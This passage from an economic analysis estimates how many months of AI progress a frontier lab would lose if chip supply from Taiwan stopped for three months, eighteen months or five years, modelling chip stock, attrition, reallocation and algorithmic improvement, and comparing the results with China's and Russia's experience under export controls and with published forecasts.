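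Some chips certainly reached Russia. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers there between April and August of that year. If each held eight H100s, the servers had about six times the computing power that Yandex and Sber had in 2021. The trade records list the Russian importers but not the final users. Yandex and Sber have disclosed little about what they installed after 2021, and none of the comparisons in the table above includes a Russian model. The nine-month figure is therefore weak evidence of how far Russia fell behind.

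### Comparing these cases with a Taiwan cutoff

China's experience allows a rough test of the method of converting lost computing power into lost time. At the end of 2025, the rest of the world had about six times as much computing power as Chinese developers could use. If a leading lab's computing power grows fourfold a year and its algorithms improve 3.5-fold, its effective compute grows 14-fold. A sixfold gap then equals

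ln 6 ÷ ln 14 ≈ 0.68 years, or about 8 months.

This is close to the lag Epoch AI and CAISI measured. Some of the agreement must be luck, since the calculation doesn't account for how each country divides its chips among labs, and Chinese labs had help from American models.

Outside help is the largest difference between these cases and a Taiwan cutoff. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, such as distillation and smuggled chips. If Taiwanese supply stopped, the leading American labs would have no better model to learn from. Smaller labs could still catch up with the leaders, as Yandex did by building on Qwen, so the gap between labs would probably narrow even if the frontier slowed.

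The evidence on inference and engineering applies better to American labs. Chinese companies served many users on weak chips and redesigned their models to suit those chips, and American labs could do the same with their older accelerators. They would have less to gain, because they have already adopted many of these methods and could read about the rest in Chinese papers.

Neither country's experience shows how long an old stock of chips lasts. China's pre-2022 chips were a tiny part of its supply, and ChinaTalk did not subtract burned-out chips from its count. Smuggled clusters, which Nvidia does not service, could help show how long chips last, but nobody has published their failure rates. In Russia, imports may have outweighed the original machines by 2024.

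The controls on China also came in steps, which gave Huawei time to build up a stockpile, and Chinese labs could rent new Nvidia chips in Malaysia. If Taiwanese supply stopped suddenly, American labs would have no such warning, and no country would have large numbers of new chips to rent out.

A Taiwan cutoff would also hit China, which would lose the growth in its rented and smuggled capacity, and its own factories would matter more. The 2026 Ascend chips that do not rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory total about 500,000 H100e. That is 2 percent of Nvidia's output for the year, but it would be a quarter of the 2 million H100e that the rest of the world would receive at the middle value for residual supply.

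## Calculating the effect of cutoffs lasting months, years or longer

A full cutoff has never happened, so estimating its effect means combining chip deliveries, chip failures, reallocation and better algorithms in one calculation. This example starts in January 2027 with 40 million H100e in operation, new chips arriving at 40 million H100e a year, and five frontier labs using half of the stock outside China.

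### New chips against failures

During a cutoff, the few chips that still arrive add to the installed stock *S*, and failures reduce it:

d*S*/d*t* = *rF* − λ*S*

*F* is the yearly inflow before the cutoff, *r* is the residual supply and λ is the attrition rate. If these stay constant, the stock after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = *rF*/λ + (*S*₀ − *rF*/λ) · exp(−λ*t*)

The stock slowly approaches *rF*/λ, the level at which new chips exactly replace failed ones. With a residual supply of 5 percent, that level is 67 million H100e if attrition is 3 percent and 22 million if it is 9 percent. At 9 percent attrition, the stock takes almost eight years to get halfway there.

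A small residual supply would be enough to hold the stock steady. A stock *S* that triples every year grows at a rate of ln 3 × *S*, so the yearly inflow *F* is about 1.1 *S*. New chips replace failures when *rF* = λ*S*, which gives *r* = λ ÷ 1.1. A residual supply of about 8 percent of the earlier inflow would therefore offset attrition of 9 percent. At the slower growth of late 2026, the inflow about equals the stock, so the required share is 9 percent.

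Most of the loss from a cutoff would come from chips that are never added. If the stock had kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would have gained 128 million H100e in eighteen months. Failures over the same period would remove about 2 million at 3 percent attrition, or 6 million at 9 percent.

### Inputs for the low, middle and high cases

In the table below, the low case leaves a lab with the least computing power and the high case with the most.

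| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods already outside Taiwan | 4 weeks of deliveries (3 million H100e) | 8 weeks (6 million) | 12 weeks (9 million) |
| Residual supply, first two years | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Residual supply, later years | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Attrition rate, first two years | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| Attrition rate, later years | 20% | 9% | 3% |
| Part of other users' chips that labs take over | One tenth | One quarter | One half |
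| Algorithms | Ideas get harder to find quickly (β = 1) | More slowly (β = 0.5) | As in the middle case, with AI systems' research skill doubling every 14 months |

The values for the first two years come from the evidence on packaging plants, hardware failures, cloud contracts and fixed experimental compute, while those for later years are rougher. Twenty to thirty percent was a fair guess for residual supply in the third year, and the wider range allows for new factories being delayed or continuing to expand. Attrition rises in later years because the chips would be reaching the age at which many of Titan's GPUs failed.

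The calculation changes in two ways for a three-month cutoff. Residual supply is 2 percent in all three cases, because no new package would pass its tests in time. The labs also take over no chips from others, because even a short notice period lasts about three months.

The example lab starts with 6 million H100e, roughly what OpenAI probably has. Without a cutoff, its computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year, as fast as the stock of installed AI chips, and its algorithms would improve 3.5-fold a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has been growing faster than 2.6-fold a year, so the calculation somewhat understates what they would lose in the first year.

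### Results for three months, eighteen months and five years

The lab's effective compute is 1 when the cutoff begins. All figures describe the last day of the cutoff.

| Length | Quantity | Low | Middle | High | No cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | World stock (million H100e) | 42 | 46 | 49 | 51 |
| | Lab's computing power (million H100e) | 6.3 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| | Lab's effective compute | 1.39 | 1.53 | 1.66 | 1.74 |
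| | **Months of progress lost** | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| 18 months | World stock (million H100e) | 39 | 47 | 57 | 168 |
| | Lab's computing power (million H100e) | 6.4 | 8.8 | 13 | 25 |
| | Lab's effective compute | 3.1 | 5.5 | 10 | 27 |
| | **Months of progress lost** | 12 | 9 | 5 | |
| 5 years | World stock (million H100e) | 30 | 62 | 101 | 4,800 |
| | Lab's computing power (million H100e) | 4.9 | 12 | 23 | 710 |
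| | Lab's effective compute | 5.9 | 33 | 250 | 62,000 |
| | **Months of progress lost** | 50 | 41 | 30 | |

Without a cutoff, compute would grow 2.6-fold in the first year, from 40 million H100e to 104 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, projected a similar total of 100 million by December 2027.

The five-year figure of 4.8 billion H100e is not a forecast, because that many chips would need about 4,400 gigawatts at the density of today's largest sites. If spending on chips stopped growing at the end of 2028 and each dollar bought 30 percent more computing power every year, the stock would reach about 1.4 billion H100e instead. The lab in the middle case would still lose the same number of months, because after five years of cutoff it would be where the old path would have taken it by August 2028, before the slowdown began.

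### From effective compute to months

Without a cutoff, the lab's effective compute would grow 2.6 × 3.5 = 9.1-fold a year. If it reaches *E* after a cutoff of *T* months, the progress lost is

*T* − 12 × ln *E* ÷ ln 9.1

In the middle case, *E* is 5.5 after eighteen months. The old path would have reached that level in 9.3 months, so the lab has lost 8.7 months.

A month here means a month of progress at the old pace, which doesn't measure how much worse the models would be. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, rises with effective compute to the power 0.454. If effective compute grew 9.1-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every eight months, close to the seven-month doubling that METR measured between 2019 and 2025. After an eighteen-month cutoff, the lab would have a fifth of the effective compute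 it would otherwise have had, and its systems would complete tasks about half as long. After a five-year cutoff, the tasks would be about a thirtieth as long.

The loss could be greater for hard tasks. In the main version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, AI systems that can complete week-long tasks arrive two years later with slower spending. The delay grows to seven years if extra computing power helps less as models improve, an assumption their data weakly support.

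### How much each source of progress contributes

Comparing the logarithms of the gains shows how many months of progress at the old pace each source contributes. The figures are for the middle case.

| Source of progress | 3 months | 18 months | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the world stock | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Chips taken over from other users | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Better algorithms | 1.6 | 7.2 | 15.4 |
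| Total | 2.3 | 9.3 | 19.0 |

Algorithms contribute most to progress however long the cutoff lasts, but in a short cutoff they would improve almost as fast as they would have without it. The lab's loss would therefore depend mainly on deliveries. The lab would lose 1.0 months of progress if four weeks of goods were already outside Taiwan, and 0.3 months if twelve weeks were. A quick deal for existing chips would help about as much. If the lab obtained a site the size of Colossus 1, which Anthropic took over within about a month, its loss would fall from 0.7 to 0.4 months.

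Eighteen months into a cutoff, the goods in transit would already be installed, and reallocation would be the largest source of additional hardware. A lab that took a quarter of other users' chips would recover 1.2 months. If it had split its own chips evenly between R&D and inference, moving half of its inference chips to R&D would give it 1.5 times as much R&D compute and recover another 2.2 months. Together these moves would recover about 3.4 months, but the lab would serve far fewer users.

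In a five-year cutoff, hardware failures and replacement factories begin to matter. Without new factories, failures would reduce the stock from about 47 million H100e after two years to 36 million after five. With residual supply at 25 percent from the third year, the stock would instead grow to 62 million. The stock would also be old, and the Blackwell generation could still do much of the world's AI work in 2032. Normally, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA chip production*, a chip generation falls below half of Nvidia's cumulative computing power about four years after its introduction, because newer chips overtake it.

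### The delay after supply resumes

The loss would keep growing after the factories reopened, because an empty fab would take 16 weeks to ship its first accelerators and installing them may take another three months.

| | Middle case, loss when the stop ends | When new accelerators ship | When they are running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month stop | 0.7 months | 2.7 months | 4.5 months |
| Eighteen-month stop | 8.7 months | 11.4 months | 13.6 months |

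A three-month stop that destroyed the half-finished chips in the fabs would therefore be several times as damaging as the first results table suggests. The world would have about 46 million H100e when shipments resumed, instead of 68 million. If the half-finished chips survived and packaging could restart using dies already in stock, the first shipments would come after about 8 weeks, and the loss by then would be about 1.7 months.

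These figures also leave out any slow return to full output. TSMC would have missed months of expansion as well as production, so even after output returned to the 2026 rate, supply would be lower than it would have been without the cutoff.

### Changing one input at a time

The next table shows how the middle-case losses of 8.7 and 41 months change when one input at a time takes its low or high value.

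| Input changed | Loss after 18 months | Loss after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| How algorithms respond to fixed experimental compute | 10.2 to 7.4 | 46 to 34 |
| Lab's growth without a cutoff (fourfold or twofold a year) | 10.2 to 7.5 | 44 to 38 |
| Part of other users' chips taken over | 9.4 to 7.7 | 42 to 40 |
| Attrition rate | 9.2 to 8.6 | 43 to 40 |
| Residual supply | 8.9 to 8.1 | 43 to 39 |
| Goods already outside Taiwan | 9.1 to 8.4 | 41 to 41 |

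The loss depends most on how well algorithms keep improving when experimental compute stops growing, and on how fast the lab would have grown without the cutoff. None of the other inputs changes the loss from an eighteen-month cutoff by more than about a month. Even if attrition were 20 percent from the first day, that loss would rise only to about 10 months.

The starting speed of algorithmic progress has little effect on how much a lab loses in a cutoff. Any starting rate between 1.5-fold and 60-fold a year gives a loss of 9 to 10 months from an eighteen-month cutoff. Faster progress helps the lab during the cutoff, but it also raises the path the lab would otherwise have followed. The range is wide because estimates of the rate differ greatly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, rejects the claim of steady exponential gains. It notes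 that nanochat, a small open project, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 at one six-hundredth of the training cost. Over about seven years, that is a 2.5-fold fall a year, or about 1.9-fold after allowing for cheaper hardware. MIRI has estimated up to 60-fold a year for catching up with existing models.

AI systems that keep getting better at choosing experiments would make a much bigger difference. If the recent three-month doubling in *TasteVal* continued and carried over to large experiments, the lab would finish an eighteen-month cutoff less than half a month behind the old path. It would still have lost some progress, because the same AI systems would have achieved more with more chips. The three-month trend is less than a year old, so the high case uses the older doubling time of 14 months.

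An error in the count of installed chips hardly affects the months lost. If Epoch AI had overestimated all sales by a quarter, the stock and the inflow would both be too high by the same proportion, so their ratio would not change. An error in installation delays can change the ratio, but the effect is similar to that of a few weeks more or less of goods on the way.

### Common errors

A company can keep using its chips after writing them off over three years. With attrition of 3 percent a year for two years and 9 percent in the third, about 34 million of the 40 million H100e would still work in January 2030. An analyst who treated the three-year accounting life as the chips' physical life would count none of them.

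It is also easy to overcount the gains from reallocation. If labs that use half of the available stock could increase their computing power by 25% a year just by taking over other users' chips, they would have the entire stock after 3.1 years. Applying that gain in all five years would give them 50% more chips than exist and understate the five-year loss by five months.

Extending the old algorithmic trend unchanged makes the largest difference, reducing the loss from 8.7 to 5.7 months in an eighteen-month cutoff and from 41 to 22 months in a five-year one. The trend comes from years when labs kept running more and larger experiments. According to the LessWrong comment *Fwiw it's unclear to me whether epoch's methodology would make this mistake*, Anson Ho, who led the best-known study of the trend, mostly accepts Gundlach and colleagues' argument that some gains depend on scale.

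Researchers would still find many improvements during a cutoff, so progress would not stop completely. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of computing power. Applied literally to a stock that does not grow, this rule implies that an eighteen-month cutoff would lose eighteen months of progress. But the rule describes the rate at which progress eventually settles after a change, and with no growth in experiments, reaching that rate would take years.

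*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, predicts a milder effect. It says limits on computing power will slow progress "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms will partly make up for it. That investment helps only a little in the version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues that includes human researchers. If staff numbers keep rising at the recent rate, halving the growth of computing power reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The disagreement is about how much extra researchers can achieve without extra chips, which is also the input that most affects the results in the table.

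### Published forecasts of a Taiwan cutoff

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), expected an invasion of Taiwan to delay transformative AI (AI able to do nearly all valuable human work cheaply) by years. They expected TSMC's output for AI to fall drastically "for many years", so their forecast is best compared with the five-year result, a loss of 30 to 50 months, and it agrees fairly well with that result.

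Their forecast applied only if the invasion came before the world had built enough computing hardware for transformative AI. In June 2023, when they wrote it, there was very little. Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to about 640,000 H100e from the start of 2022 to that month, not counting older chips or Amazon's. The stock at the end of 2026 is about 60 times as large. Nobody knows how much hardware would be enough, but a cutoff in 2027 is much less likely to come before that point than one in 2023 would have been. The calculation here models progress as gradual, so it has no such threshold.

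How long Taiwan's output would be missing is even less certain. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong post, cites one report that estimates other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion that predicts world microprocessor output at "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". TSMC's chairman has suggested that it takes about five years to go from choosing a new manufacturer to volume production.

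These estimates differ partly because they describe different things. A rival that caught up with TSMC's technology in 20 months would still not have as many factories or packaging lines. If all of Taiwan's output returned after 20 months, a lab would have lost about 10 months of progress by then in the middle case. If rivals had the technology by then but could add volume only slowly, the five-year result would be the better guide.

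The 15-year forecast assumes the loss of Taiwan's engineers and suppliers as well as its factories, so plants elsewhere could not easily replace its output. Residual supply would then stay close to zero for a very long time. If no new chips were made after the goods in transit arrived, the middle attrition rates would leave about 13 million H100e after 15 years, which is an optimistic estimate for chips that old. Algorithms would keep improving, but the lab would make less than two years of normal progress in the whole period. Such a collapse seems unlikely for AI chips, because TSMC already makes Blackwell dies in Arizona and governments would give AI chips priority. It is more plausible for the chip industry as a whole, which uses far more wafers.

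The LessWrong post says a conflict would almost certainly slow AI, but it doesn't estimate the length of the delay and calls for someone to model it. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, another post there, simulates when a Chinese rival would overtake OpenBrain, the fictional American lab in the AI 2027 scenario. In the simulation, the supply of new chips to American companies falls by a factor of 12 to 18 after the invasion, leaving 6 to 8 percent of the original supply, a little above the middle value used here.

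Two assumptions make the simulation more optimistic about American hardware. OpenBrain's computing power rises 2.5-fold at once because the government gives it its rivals' chips, but the other American labs would lose what it gained. The code also assumes that the invasion doesn't affect the factories' ability to expand, so the reduced supply grows 3.4-fold a year from the day of the invasion. After an 18-fold cut, OpenBrain's supply would return to its old level in about two and a half years, or just over a year and a half with the rivals' share included, but factories take longer than that to build. The simulation also has no term for ideas getting harder to find, so a lab with a fixed number of chips would keep improving at the same speed forever.

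Josh You of Epoch AI considers a milder case, in which spending on AI chips stops growing around 2029. He sees no reason to expect a "wall", since companies would keep buying chips, the chips would keep improving, and labs could still train new models with a fixed amount of computing power. In a cutoff, only the last of these would fully hold. If spending had gone flat in January 2027 and each dollar bought 30 percent more computing power every year, the stock would still have grown from 40 to 86 million H100e in the first year and to about 450 million after five. In the middle case of a cutoff, it reaches 62 million. Flat spending is much less severe because a year's purchases at the 2026 rate equal the entire installed stock.
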